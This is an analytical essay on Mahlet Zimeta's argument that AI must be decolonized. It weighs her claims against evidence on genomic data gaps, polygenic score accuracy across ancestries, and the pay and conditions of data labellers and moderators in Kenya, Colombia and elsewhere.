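# Mahlet Zimeta on including African and Global South perspectives in AI governance

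## Who Mahlet Zimeta is and what the argument says

Mahlet Zimeta, often known as Milly, is an Ethiopian-British philosopher, writer and data-policy specialist. Her main statement on artificial intelligence (AI) is *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential*, a short essay for *The World Today*, the magazine of Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London. Zimeta (2023) argues that AI will bring a new kind of colonial harm unless a wider range of people help to shape it.

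The essay is relevant to a larger debate about AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Much of that debate is about who gets a say. The Global South (the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, most of them former colonies) has most of the world's people, yet the best-known AI systems come mainly from American and Chinese companies. Calls to "decolonize" AI grew out of imbalances like this one. In *What does decolonising AI really mean?*, Della Ratta (2025) describes the phrase as a mantra in universities and cultural venues worldwide.

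### Career and bylines

Zimeta trained as a philosopher. She read philosophy, politics and economics at Somerville College, Oxford, then took an MPhil at King's College, Cambridge, and a doctorate at York, according to her Rainforest Journalism Fund grantee profile, *M. G. Zimeta*.

Much of her early policy work was in health research. *Dr Mahlet Zimeta*, a profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists posts at the Medical Research Council and at the National Institute for Health Research, where she managed the policy research portfolio. She then ran research partnerships in health and finance at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. She also led a policy programme on data and digital disruption at the Royal Society, the country's scientific academy. Her health posts may explain why medicine is the first and longest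 example in the 2023 essay.

From September 2020 to November 2022, Zimeta was Head of Public Policy at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London non-profit that works on how organisations share and use data. According to her ODI staff profile, *Dr Mahlet (Milly) Zimeta*, she led the institute's engagement with the UK National Data Strategy, the UK's presidency of the G7 and the reform of British data-protection law. She also led its work on inclusive data, the part of the job closest to her later essay. The profile also lists several of her pieces that approach data through science fiction, including "Le Guin and data subversions" and "Asimov and data mirrors".

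Zimeta later worked at techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, most likely at some point between September 2023 and September 2025. The Centre for Science and Policy still gives her current post as techUK's Head of AI, Data and Digital Identity, but its page is undated. The Chatham House essay of September 2023 describes her as "Freelance", and techUK listed Katherine Holden in what looks like the same job at a summit that year, so Zimeta probably joined later. She had left by September 2025, when the consumer organisation Which? began to publish consultation responses under her name, and techUK's *AI in Enterprise* names Kir Nuthi as Head of AI and Data. Zimeta's latest known post is Head of Digital and Data Policy at Which?, the title given on its author page, *Dr Mahlet ("Milly") Zimeta*.

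Zimeta also has a career in journalism, under the byline M.G. Zimeta. The Rainforest Journalism Fund lists work for *The Paris Review*, *The Atlantic* and *Prospect*, broadcasts for the BBC, and reporting on subjects including neo-Nazi militia in Ukraine and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa. Zimeta's contributor page at the London Review of Books has blog posts from 2016 to January 2025 on Cambodian elections, a West End play and a Pride service in Berlin, among other topics.

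### Decolonization, data colonialism and algorithmic colonization

Zimeta uses "decolonization" to mean more than the end of colonial rule, its everyday meaning. For her, it starts with facing up to what allowed Europeans to colonize other peoples and to the methods they used, including "predatory business models" and social rankings imposed by force. It also involves identifying the longer-term effects, such as economic and environmental injustice, then repairing them and preventing a repeat. Zimeta holds that until societies finish this work, the factors behind colonization will continue to affect how people develop and deploy AI.

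The idea that colonial patterns outlive colonial rule predates the AI debate. *The Return of East India Companies*, a Data-Pop Alliance discussion piece on AI in Africa, traces it to Aníbal Quijano, who coined the term "coloniality of power" in the late 1990s, and to Walter Mignolo, who expanded it. Both writers see modernity and coloniality as aspects of the same phenomenon.

The term "data colonialism", which Zimeta's essay does not use, comes from the scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. They argue that taking data from people for profit continues colonial appropriation. Empires took land, labour and minerals, and companies now take the record of daily life, such as what people buy and where they go, as a raw material. Couldry and Mejias apply this thesis to people everywhere, including the residents of rich countries. Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues observed in *Decolonizing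 Data, One Language at a Time* (2023) that the idea was gaining traction. The press sometimes uses the term more narrowly. In The Star's *African tech startups take aim at AI 'colonialism'* (2023), it means the appropriation of Global South data by big technology companies. The same article quotes Moiloa of Lelapa AI, a company that makes tools for under-represented African languages, who fears that outsiders will take data as they once took material resources, process it and sell it back.

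"Algorithmic colonization" is cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane's term, and it refers specifically to Africa. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) compares traditional colonialism, in which mostly governments dominated societies by brute force, with algorithmic colonialism, in which mostly corporations do so by controlling digital infrastructure and presenting their products as solutions to social problems. Birhane adds that the line between governments and corporations is fuzzy because each depends on the other.

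Birhane discusses Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would use satellite images and computer vision to map the population density of most of Africa. Facebook presented the project as humanitarian aid and as a way to connect the unconnected. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge of the continent's population. Birhane also discusses financial technology firms that track borrowers' browsing history, locations and phone top-ups to decide who is creditworthy.

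The other half of the idea is dependence. Birhane quotes a claim that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which leaves local developers to write add-ons for foreign packages. The figure comes from a web page by the group Knowledge Commons Brasil, so it deserves some caution. Imported tools may also fit badly. Birhane's best evidence for this is a 2019 comparison by Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond, who found that mammography, a success in rich countries, is not an effective way to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger on average, tend to arrive with advanced disease and have fewer treatments open to them, so self-examination and examination by a clinician serve them better. Birhane infers that health software designed in the West could go wrong in a similar way, which is a reasonable warning, though the comparison did not test any software.

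Birhane specifies that she is criticizing a business model, not AI as such or even Western AI. She praises a machine-learning model, from a Kenyan researcher's team, that diagnoses disease in cassava plants.

Zimeta's term, decolonization, names a remedy, while the terms used by Couldry and Mejias and by Birhane name harms. Couldry and Mejias are concerned with what companies take out of people's lives. Birhane shares that concern but gives as much weight to the software, foreign values and lasting need for the supplier that companies bring in.

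Zimeta's argument is also in tension with the data colonialism thesis, which is easy to miss because their vocabulary is so similar. A large part of Zimeta's complaint is that too little data exists about formerly colonized peoples, while Couldry and Mejias complain that companies take too much. A company could fill the gaps that worry Zimeta by doing what Couldry and Mejias condemn. Birhane's paper raises both concerns. She objects to talk of "mining" Africans for data, but she also regrets that nobody has yet mapped Ethiopia's gender inequalities through data. She judges data collection by who does it, whether people consent and whose welfare it serves.

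### The argument of the 2023 essay

Zimeta writes for a general reader and does not number any premises. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. European colonization erased or sidelined some peoples, and as a result they are missing from much of today's data.
2. AI that learns from such data serves those peoples badly, and it also loses knowledge that would be useful to everyone.
3. Most AI development follows extractive business models, which take labour, data or resources from a community while most of the gain goes elsewhere. Models of this kind drove colonization.
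4. A wider range of perspectives would help to correct both the gaps and the extraction.
5. So decolonizing AI benefits everyone.

The first two steps of the argument depend on how AI models work. A model finds patterns in the data its developers give it, and it is less reliable for people whom that data leaves out. Zimeta's main example is genomic research, where most of the data comes from people of white European ancestry. A model trained on this data may harm patients from other populations by working poorly for them. Some genetic variants may also exist only in communities that nobody has studied, and one of them might hold the clue to a new drug. Patients everywhere, including Europeans, would then miss out on that drug. Zimeta extends the point to national statistics. Where official figures under-represent some communities, AI will be less useful to governments in education, justice,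 transport and housing, with negative consequences "for us all".

The third premise moves from knowledge to profit. Zimeta points to the environmental costs of large models and to the low-paid workers who label data, and adds that colonization also involved controlling populations so that extraction could continue. She cites a 2022 investigation led by the journalist Karen Hao for *MIT Technology Review* into AI tools used for surveillance and political exclusion. She also doubts how far the field aims at public benefit, citing a 2022 study by Birhane, separate from the Africa paper, which found that only about 15% of the most influential AI research papers connected their work to any societal need and that 1% considered possible negative aspects.

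The fourth premise has the least support. Zimeta reasons that if imposing a narrow imagination on a wider world helped make colonization possible, then part of decolonization is "fostering of a richer range of perspectives". Her examples include researchers at the AI company DeepMind who look for ways to make Western norms less central, and the Indigenous Protocol and AI Working Group, which asks what indigenous ways of knowing could contribute to AI. Including more perspectives would fairly clearly help with missing data, since people from a community are more likely to notice when it is absent. It is less clear how this would change a business model, because a company that profits from cheap labour can listen to many perspectives and go on paying the same wage. Zimeta seems to see this, since she also looks to company disclosure of social and environmental effects as a remedy for extraction.

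Zimeta concludes by appealing to shared interest as well as justice. She more or less says that colonized peoples are owed repair, but she adds that everyone else stands to gain too. She quotes the *AI Decolonial Manyfesto*, a collective statement: "We owe each other our mutual futures." She describes freedom as "flourishing through mutually respectful interdependence", rather than independence alone.

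Readers who feel no responsibility for colonial history can still accept the appeal to interest. This appeal is stronger in some parts of the argument than in others. Everybody loses when a drug goes undiscovered, but low pay for data labelling hurts the workers while saving money for the company and perhaps its customers, so the argument about labour has to rest mainly on justice. Shared interest also doesn't settle the terms on which communities should supply their missing data. A drug company could collect genomes in a poor country and develop a medicine that helps patients worldwide, and the donors might still be unable to afford it.

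Zimeta's optimism about the present is also open to question. She writes that colonialism lasted because empires competed and colonizers were distant from the material consequences of their actions, and she contrasts this with today's "era of international cooperation and multicultural perspectives". But her own example of data labelling fits the older description rather well, because the workers are typically in low-income countries, far from the offices of the companies whose systems they help to train.

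### What Zimeta has not written about

Zimeta's essay, a four-minute read, refers to low-income countries, marginalized communities and the global poor, but does not contain the words "Africa", "Global South" or "AI governance". The only country she names is Finland, in an aside about prison labour. She mentions the sustainable development goals but discusses no international forum, so she takes no position in the essay on whether African governments should have more seats, votes or vetoes in any particular body. Her argument concerns formerly colonized peoples in general, so it is reasonable to apply it to Africa, but the African evidence has to come from other writers such as Birhane.

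While at the ODI, Zimeta gave a keynote at an international roundtable on how multilateral organisations could contribute to data governance, a subject related to AI governance. The other two keynote speakers were Steve MacFeely of the World Health Organization and the Kenyan economist Njuguna Ndung'u. The Center for Global Development's brief on the roundtable, *How can multilaterals strengthen global data governance*, describes such organisations as "inherently top-down, slow to adapt" and says they struggle with problems that stem from historical inequities. This is close in spirit to Zimeta's essay, but the brief presents it as a general finding of the roundtable and does not attribute it to her.

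She does not appear to have published a follow-up on Africa or international AI governance. The latest post on her London Review of Books page, from January 2025, is about a Tokyo restaurant where robots chat with diners using OpenAI's software. The four items on her Which? page, dated September 2025 to April 2026, are all responses to consultations in Britain. Three concern AI in retail finance, AI in telecoms, and a proposed "AI Growth Lab" for trying out AI products under regulators' supervision. In the Growth Lab response, Which? (2025) asks the government to monitor benefits and harms to consumers.

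## People missing from the data

Zimeta's argument starts with missing data. Her main example, genomic research, is the easiest part to check because researchers have counted whose DNA goes into genetic studies and measured how well the resulting models work for different groups. She extends the argument to government statistics, but there is much less evidence for that claim.

### How missing data makes a model fail

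Genomic researchers look for links between people's DNA and their health. Their standard method is the genome-wide association study. They compare the DNA of thousands of people, find the places where it differs (each difference is a "variant") and estimate how strongly each variant goes with a disease or trait. They can then add up these estimates for a new person, which gives a polygenic score:

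score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each b is that variant's estimated effect. The b values are estimated from the people in the original study, so the score can be inaccurate for people who are genetically unlike them.

One reason is that researchers can't estimate the effect of a variant that none of their participants carry. In *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function*, Kamiza, Chikowore and colleagues (2026) found a variant linked to kidney function that makes up about 9% of gene copies in their southern African data. It does not occur in the European and East Asian reference data, so a score built on data from Europeans would leave it out.

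Another reason is that many variants in a score are only markers, which don't affect the disease themselves but sit close to a variant that does. People usually inherit the two together, but how reliably this happens depends on a population's history. Navoly explains in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics* that the migration out of Africa 50,000–100,000 years ago involved a sharp drop in population size. Populations outside Africa therefore tend to inherit DNA in longer unbroken blocks, while African populations have shorter blocks and more genetic variety. As a result, a marker that works well in Britain may not be reliably inherited with the causal variant in Uganda.

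A polygenic score is a simple statistical model that many people would not call AI, but more complex systems can have the same problem. The Academy of Medical Sciences warns in *Genomics and Artificial Intelligence* that people of European descent dominate the genome databases used to train AI, and that some tools perform poorly on people of other ancestries.

Zimeta's example fits less well for genomic AI models that learn mainly from DNA sequences, often across many species, because they depend much less on which people joined a study. But someone still has to test their predictions on patients, and if nearly all the available patient data is European, the test won't show how well the model works for anyone else.

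### The 86% and 12% figures

Zimeta writes that 86% of genomic research uses the genes of people with white European ancestry, who are roughly 12% of the world's population. She cites a 2022 report in *Nature Medicine*, evidently by Fatumo, Chikowore and colleagues. The report gives the European share as 86.3% in June 2021, up from 81% in 2016. The shares for East Asian, African and South Asian ancestry were 5.9%, 1.1% and 0.8%.

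The African figure overstates how well people in Africa are represented, because most of those participants were African Americans. Fatumo and colleagues add that more than 90% of Africa's ethnolinguistic groups have no representative genetic data.

The 12% figure is less well supported. It does not appear in the text of the paper, and two of the paper's authors, Fatumo and Kuchenbaecker, write in *The road to health equity in genomic research* that people of European descent make up 16% of the world's population. Zimeta also describes everyone else as "nearly eight billion people", which was roughly the population of the whole world in 2023. By her own percentages, it should be about seven billion.

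If 12% of people supply 86% of the data, as in her figures, their share of the data is about 7.2 times their share of humanity (86/12). For everyone else, the figure is about 0.16 (14/88). People of European ancestry are therefore about 45 times as well represented as everyone else. If 16% of people count as European instead, the ratio falls to about 32. The ratio depends a lot on who is counted, but the imbalance is huge either way.

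The gap is even larger for Africans. In *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge*, Corpas, Pius and colleagues (2024) put the 2023 share at 86.5% for Europeans and 0.47% for Africans, not counting African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans. Their population estimates imply that Europeans are about 17% of humanity and sub-Saharan Africans about 16%. On those numbers, a person of European ancestry is about 170 times as well represented as a sub-Saharan African.

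The newest figures for the European share are higher again. Corpas and colleagues report 94.48% in September 2024, and Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, report 90.53% in mid-2025. Both figures come from an online monitor that counts a person again for every study that uses their data. In 2021 it showed about 3.7 billion participants in the United Kingdom, a country of 67 million people. Much of this comes from researchers repeatedly using UK Biobank, a large British database that is easy to access. The percentages therefore describe whose data researchers use, rather than how many people have given DNA, and Corpas and colleagues note that the absolute number of non-European genomes is rising. The usage figure is arguably the right one for Zimeta's purposes, since the data researchers use is what ends up in models.

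### Do the models work worse for other people?

Polygenic scores built from European data are, on average, much less accurate for people of other ancestries. In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) tested these scores for more than 50 traits. Their British sample, from UK Biobank, had about 163,000 people of European ancestry, 11,400 of South Asian, 2,200 of East Asian and 9,500 of African ancestry. Their American sample had about 12,800 people of European and 3,600 of African ancestry. For each group, they measured how much of the variation in a trait the score explained beyond what age, sex and broad ancestry already predicted, then divided the result by the figure for Europeans.

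In the British sample, the scores were on average 54% as accurate in people of South Asian ancestry as in people of European ancestry, 31% as accurate in people of East Asian ancestry and 28% as accurate in people of African ancestry. In the American sample, the figure for African ancestry was 23%. The abstract gives a single figure of 24% for African ancestry. The loss of accuracy varied widely by trait. In people of African ancestry, scores for substances measured in the blood kept 36% of their accuracy, but scores for cognition and education kept only 12%.

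Other work supports this. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, a review of the field, cites studies of 17 and 245 traits that found losses of about 80% in African-ancestry groups. Pomales-Matos and colleagues describe a 2024 study of heart disease in which the scores reached 0.77 for white Europeans and 0.66 for people of African ancestry, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

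Sometimes the gap leaves a doctor unable to predict how a patient will respond to a drug. The gene CYP2D6 affects how the body processes up to a quarter of common drugs, including the painkiller codeine. Ethiopia bans codeine because many people there have a duplicated copy of this gene, which makes the drug dangerous for them. Corpas and colleagues found that a leading database classifies 35% of sub-Saharan Africans as "indeterminate" based on their versions of the gene, compared with no more than 9% of any other group.

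The evidence is mostly against the idea that the accuracy loss occurs because genes work differently in different populations. If that were the cause, more data from everyone would not produce one model that works for everyone, which would weaken Zimeta's argument. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* compared the effects of variants in British residents of African and European ancestry and found them nearly identical for 47 of 53 traits. Alemu and colleagues attribute 82% of the loss in African ancestry to the two problems described above, differences in how common variants are and in which ones people inherit together. More varied data can help with both.

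The data has to come from the right African populations, however, because they differ genetically. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* tested polygenic scores on people in South Africa, Uganda and the United Kingdom, and found that accuracy varied as much between African ancestries as between ancestries from different continents outside Africa. Kamiza and colleagues found that scores for kidney function predicted better when they came from genetically similar populations, though all predicted weakly.

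Ancestry is a poor guide to how well a polygenic score will work for any one person. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* found that average accuracy falls steadily with genetic distance from the training data, even among Europeans. But *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy for individuals is very noisy, and that measures of wealth and social position explain it about as well as genetic distance does.

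There is also a limit to what better genomics could do for health. *Study the forest, not only the trees* argues that environments, not genomes, produce most health disparities. If so, a model that worked equally well for everybody would leave most of those disparities in place. This doesn't refute Zimeta, who is discussing what AI needs to be useful, but it makes genomics a less important example than it first appears.

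### Does everyone lose?

The gene PCSK9 is the best example supporting Zimeta's other claim, that Europeans also miss out on drugs when data is missing. Its protein causes the liver to destroy the receptors that clear LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood.

In 2005, researchers sequenced the PCSK9 gene in 128 people with low LDL cholesterol, half of them African American. *Low LDL cholesterol in individuals of African descent* reports two variants that disable the gene, found in about 2% of African Americans but fewer than 0.1% of European Americans. Carriers had 40% less LDL cholesterol. *Proprotein Convertase Subtilisin/Kexin Type 9* describes a 15-year follow-up in which 9.7% of Black participants without the variants developed coronary heart disease, compared with only one of the 85 who had them.

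This strongly suggested that a drug could safely do what the variants did. *A narrative review of PCSK9 inhibitors* (Liu, Li and Li, 2026) reports that the European Union approved the first such drug, evolocumab, in July 2015. The drug can benefit patients of every ancestry, and in a trial of 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease, it cut major events such as heart attacks and strokes by 15%.

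The case supports Zimeta, but European DNA also pointed to the drug target. Liu and colleagues trace the link between PCSK9 and cholesterol to French families in 2003, two years before the American finding. An overactive version of the gene caused very high cholesterol in those families. White participants in the follow-up study also had a protective variant, though it lowered LDL cholesterol by only 21%. Researchers who studied only Europeans would probably have reached the same target eventually, but the African American participants' data gave much clearer evidence that blocking it would work.

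We also can't tell from one success how many drugs the world is missing. Zimeta writes that data gaps "dwarf" the gains AI brings to drug discovery, but nobody seems to have shown this. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that leaving people out of the data sometimes delays or prevents discoveries that would help everyone.

### From genomes to censuses

When Zimeta turns to national statistics, she blames the gaps on colonial erasure but gives no example.

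The Democratic Republic of Congo went four decades without a census after its 1984 count. A health ministry in such a country might use a model to estimate each district's population from satellite images and decide where to send vaccines. The model has to learn from places where somebody has counted the residents. If those counts are old or cover only a few areas, the estimates will be least reliable where records are thinnest, with no recent census to expose the mistakes. Facebook's population map of Africa, which Birhane criticised, was an attempt at this kind of estimate.

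The reasoning is sound, but Zimeta offers no figures for public services comparable to those from the genomic studies, which measured how much accuracy their models lost.

Congo held its 1984 census 24 years after independence, and war and the cost of counting people surely explain much of the delay in holding another. Colonial rule may have contributed to both, but "erasure" does not fully explain why the data is missing.

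The same is true in genomics. Fatumo and colleagues say that European and American scientists dominate the field because they have better technology, infrastructure and funding, and that these advantages are partly "related to historical and present-day exploitation". They also list political instability, a shortage of trained staff and the low priority that poor countries give to expensive genetic research. Another cause is mistrust in communities that remember researchers who abused or exploited them.

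### Who controls the new data

Collecting more data to fill these gaps can repeat the harm that Couldry and Mejias call data colonialism. Tiffin (2024), in *Viewpoint*, describes "helicopter" research, in which foreign scientists take data that African researchers have generated, analyse it elsewhere and give them little or no credit. Under the most common form of data sharing, researchers who hand over a dataset have no control over what others do with it. Tiffin also cites a 2019 study of African research on diseases such as tuberculosis and HIV, which found that almost two thirds of papers had a non-African researcher as last author, usually the senior scientist. Moiloa fears much the same about African language data.

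Communities can set the terms of research that involves them. Fatumo and colleagues give the example of the Tiwi people of northern Australia, whose land council signed an agreement that gives Tiwi people control of research priorities, information and samples in genomic studies. Tiwi people have also worked as staff on every research project in their community.

In Africa, the clearest recent example is KidneyGenAfrica, the partnership of research centres behind the 2026 kidney study. It combined data from about 26,000 people in eastern, western and southern Africa with data from about 81,000 people of African ancestry living elsewhere. Segun Fatumo, who has posts in Uganda and London, is the study's last author. The team found that variants of the APOL1 gene, which greatly raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans, are rarer in continental Africa and have weaker effects there.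 A model that used data from African Americans to represent Africans would have overestimated both the variants' frequency and their effects.

The study is good evidence that African-led teams can fill gaps others have left, but weaker evidence about control. About three quarters of the participants live outside Africa, and African scientists can lead a study without giving the people who provided their DNA a say in it. Funding is also a problem. Fatumo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that international funders supported most large-scale genomics in Africa, with the US National Institutes of Health among the most important. Navoly reports that the United States has since cut funding for research on equity and diversity.

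## Labour, profit and the comparison with colonialism

Zimeta's other main complaint is that extractive business models like those behind European colonization drive most AI development, and that many of the harms are the same. She cites journalism about low-paid data workers, two academic papers and a magazine series on AI colonialism. These sources document real problems, though her claims sometimes go beyond them.

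### Ten dollars a day

Data labellers are paid to tag or rate text, images and other material so that developers can train AI on it. Zimeta writes that workers in low-income countries typically do this work, for "as little as $10 a day". The figure comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), for which reporters interviewed nine people in Bogotá who moderated TikTok videos for Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company. Some moderators earned 1.2 million pesos (£235) a month for a six-day week, slightly more than Colombia's minimum wage, while moderators in Britain earned about £2,000. One moderator in Bogotá had a target of 900 videos a day, at about 15 seconds each. Workers who missed their targets could lose a bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary.

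Moderators decide whether a post should come down, while labellers produce examples for a model to learn from. The jobs overlap because platforms also use moderators' decisions as training data. Still, $10 a day is what one group of moderators in one city earned, so it is weak evidence of what labellers typically earn.

Zimeta also cites a Guardian article, probably *'It's destroyed me completely'* (Rowe, 2023), which is closer to her subject. In 2021 and 2022, 51 people in Nairobi reviewed text and some images for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through Sama, a Californian outsourcing company. Much of the material described rape, child abuse or suicide, and one man read up to 700 passages a day. Sama said it paid $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Four of the workers petitioned the Kenyan government to investigate, alleging that nobody had warned them adequately about the material and that they got little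 or no psychological help. Sama replied that they could see licensed therapists at any hour.

So the pay Zimeta reports in her essay is about right for both groups. Her description of the work as "often traumatizing" is harder to check, because both investigations covered people who handled unusually disturbing material. After the OpenAI contract ended, Sama offered one of the petitioners a job labelling pictures of cars.

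Her last labour example is from Finland, where prisoners label text for a company called Metroc. McMaster University's *Long hours and low wages* reports that they earn €1.54 an hour and that Metroc could not find Finnish speakers in the countries where labelling is usually cheap. This example does not fit well with the colonial comparison, because it suggests that companies will use cheap labour wherever they find the right skills, including at home.

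### Research priorities and environmental costs

Zimeta's figures on AI research come from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021). The team took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and graded how far the paper connected its work to a need in society. Two people independently graded 40% of the papers, with substantial agreement.

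They found that 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need. Another 17% mentioned one without explaining how their work connected to it, 11% explained the connection to some extent and 4% did so rigorously. Zimeta writes that only about 15% "connected their work to any societal need", but that is the share that explained the connection, and 32% mentioned a need. Her other figure, on possible harms, is accurate. One paper discussed them and another mentioned them in passing.

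The sample ends in 2019. Several conferences have since made "broader impact" statements mandatory, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), so more papers probably mention harms now. Researchers may not be thinking much more deeply about those harms, though. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that they still treat benchmark scores as enough to support claims about social benefit.

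None of this is direct evidence of extraction, since researchers can ignore society in a paper on faster algorithms without taking anything from anyone. The rise in corporate authorship is more relevant. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

On environmental harm, Zimeta relies on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she credits to Timnit Gebru, joint first author with the linguist Emily Bender. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, or people hit by floods in Sudan should suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They write that marginalized communities suffer doubly, because these communities gain least from the models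 and lose most from climate change.

Zimeta reports this faithfully. She also writes that the performance gains were disproportionately small for the cost, but the evidence for this is weaker. Bender and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, by Strubell and others, that one way of improving English-to-German translation cost about $150,000 in computing for each 0.1-point gain on a standard quality score. That estimate covers one technique on one task, so it doesn't show whether the much more capable models that followed were worth their cost. Bender and colleagues also didn't measure how much harm any particular model did to the Maldives or Sudan.

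### Karen Hao's series on AI colonialism

Zimeta writes that Hao's investigation revealed AI tools being used to exploit the global poor and "introduce digital apartheid". Hao is more careful about the comparison with colonialism. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), her introduction to the MIT Technology Review series, she writes that the AI industry does not seize land or practise mass slavery, and that accusing it of repeating that violence would diminish past traumas. She argues that it enriches the powerful at the expense of the poor by other means. Two of the series' four parts are about resistance, by ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia and by a Māori couple who are taking back control of their community's language data.

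Civil rights activists in South Africa say private surveillance is fuelling a "digital apartheid", a charge Hao adopts. The Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022) describes Vumacam, a company with more than 6,600 street cameras, most of them in Johannesburg. Private security firms rent the camera feeds, and software alerts them to wanted cars or "unusual" behaviour. In one control room, the alerts included a man running and a woman texting in a hallway. The people who can pay for this surveillance are mostly white, while those subjected to it without a say are mostly Black. Vumacam calls the activists' concerns propaganda and says its system is for preventing crime, a serious problem in the city.

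The part on Venezuela is better evidence for Zimeta's point about labour. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) follows Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who trained for the oil industry and turned to data labelling when Venezuela's economy collapsed. For a while she averaged $70 a week, about what a call centre had paid her, and could work from home while ill. Then more people joined and tasks became scarce. In some weeks she made $6 to $8, too little to withdraw. Scale AI, another labelling company, recruited Venezuelans with promises of minimum hourly pay and bonuses, then cut the bonuses in early 2021 and closed the programme that April.

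### Kenyan data workers since 2023

Sama is the best-documented African employer in this business. In 2023 it invited Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that scores employers, to assess its offices in Kenya and Uganda. Sama scored 0 out of 10 at first, then 5 after promising 24 changes. In a follow-up, Fairwork (2025) lowered the score to 3.

Sama's lowest salary in Kenya, 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, was above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama left workers' dependants out of its food costs. No worker had a permanent contract, even after several years. Sama "benched" people between contracts, and they waited without pay in the hope of another. It had adopted a policy on freedom of association but recognised no independent union, and workers told Fairwork they were afraid to organise.

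Fairwork spoke to only 32 workers. Sama refused to allow access to its sites or a survey of its staff, so the researchers recruited people through unions, other contacts and social media, which may have attracted the unhappiest workers. But a separate survey gives a similar picture of pay. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports 57 responses from Kenyan data workers, most of them graduates. Respondents had earned an average of about $200 in the previous month from their main platform or employer. Most made at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living and work costs. This survey was also small and voluntary, and it took place during mass layoffs.

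Workers have organised in response. The Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group, had 800 members in 2025 and 1,100 by June 2026. AFP (2025) reported that the group was planning a code of conduct that would include employment contracts, equitable pay, breaks and psychological support. Kenya has no law specific to data labelling.

Others have gone to court, mostly over content moderation for Meta, the owner of Facebook. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that the former moderator Daniel Motaung sued Sama in May 2022 over working conditions. Another 43 moderators began a case in March 2023, arguing that Meta was also responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. In The Guardian's *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, a former moderator later put the number of people in a class action at 185. Some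 former Sama moderators have been diagnosed with work-related post-traumatic stress disorder, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). Sama called the allegations against it inaccurate, and Meta said it requires its contractors to provide industry-leading pay and support.

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 but kept other work for Meta. In April 2026, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended that contract too. In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the company was winding down.

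### Four features of colonial rule

Zimeta's essay names four features of European colonization: extraction, control that kept the extraction going, rivalry between empires, and the colonizers' distance from the consequences.

AI shares the first feature, extraction, at least in part. The moderators in Bogotá earned less than an eighth of what their British counterparts did for much the same work. Lower living costs explain some of that gap. We would need to know how much the work is worth to the client to show that most of the gain goes elsewhere, but none of Zimeta's sources estimates this. OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total, according to documents that TIME obtained and Condia describes. This is tiny compared with what ChatGPT later earned, but labelling was only one of many inputs.

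Employers exercise plenty of control inside the workplace. Sama's workers described constant monitoring and a fear of losing their next contract if they complained, and Teleperformance went to court to dissolve a Colombian union's registration. These practices help keep labour cheap, which is the connection between control and extraction that Zimeta has in mind. The Johannesburg cameras are a weaker example because they protect paying customers from crime and don't keep anybody working for an AI company, although a sales engineer for one supplier said that South Africa is often where companies test their technology.

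Rival empires kept each other out of their territories, whereas Vumacam combines Chinese and Swedish cameras with Danish software and a system first developed for the Australian military. This mix of suppliers is also evidence against the claim in *Surveillance in South Africa* that digital colonialism gives the United States "unprecedented control over South African affairs". Competition still hurts workers, because labelling companies compete on price and can move to wherever people are most desperate. Meta could leave by ending a contract, whereas empires usually fought to keep their colonies.

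The closest match with colonialism is the distance between the worker and the client. Outsourcing puts at least one company between them, and some workers don't know who the client is. A Kenyan woman whom Coda Story interviewed had trained software for an AI company whose name she never learned. The Kenyan lawsuits are partly an attempt to close this distance by making Meta answer for what happened in a contractor's office.

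### Choice, wages and African agency

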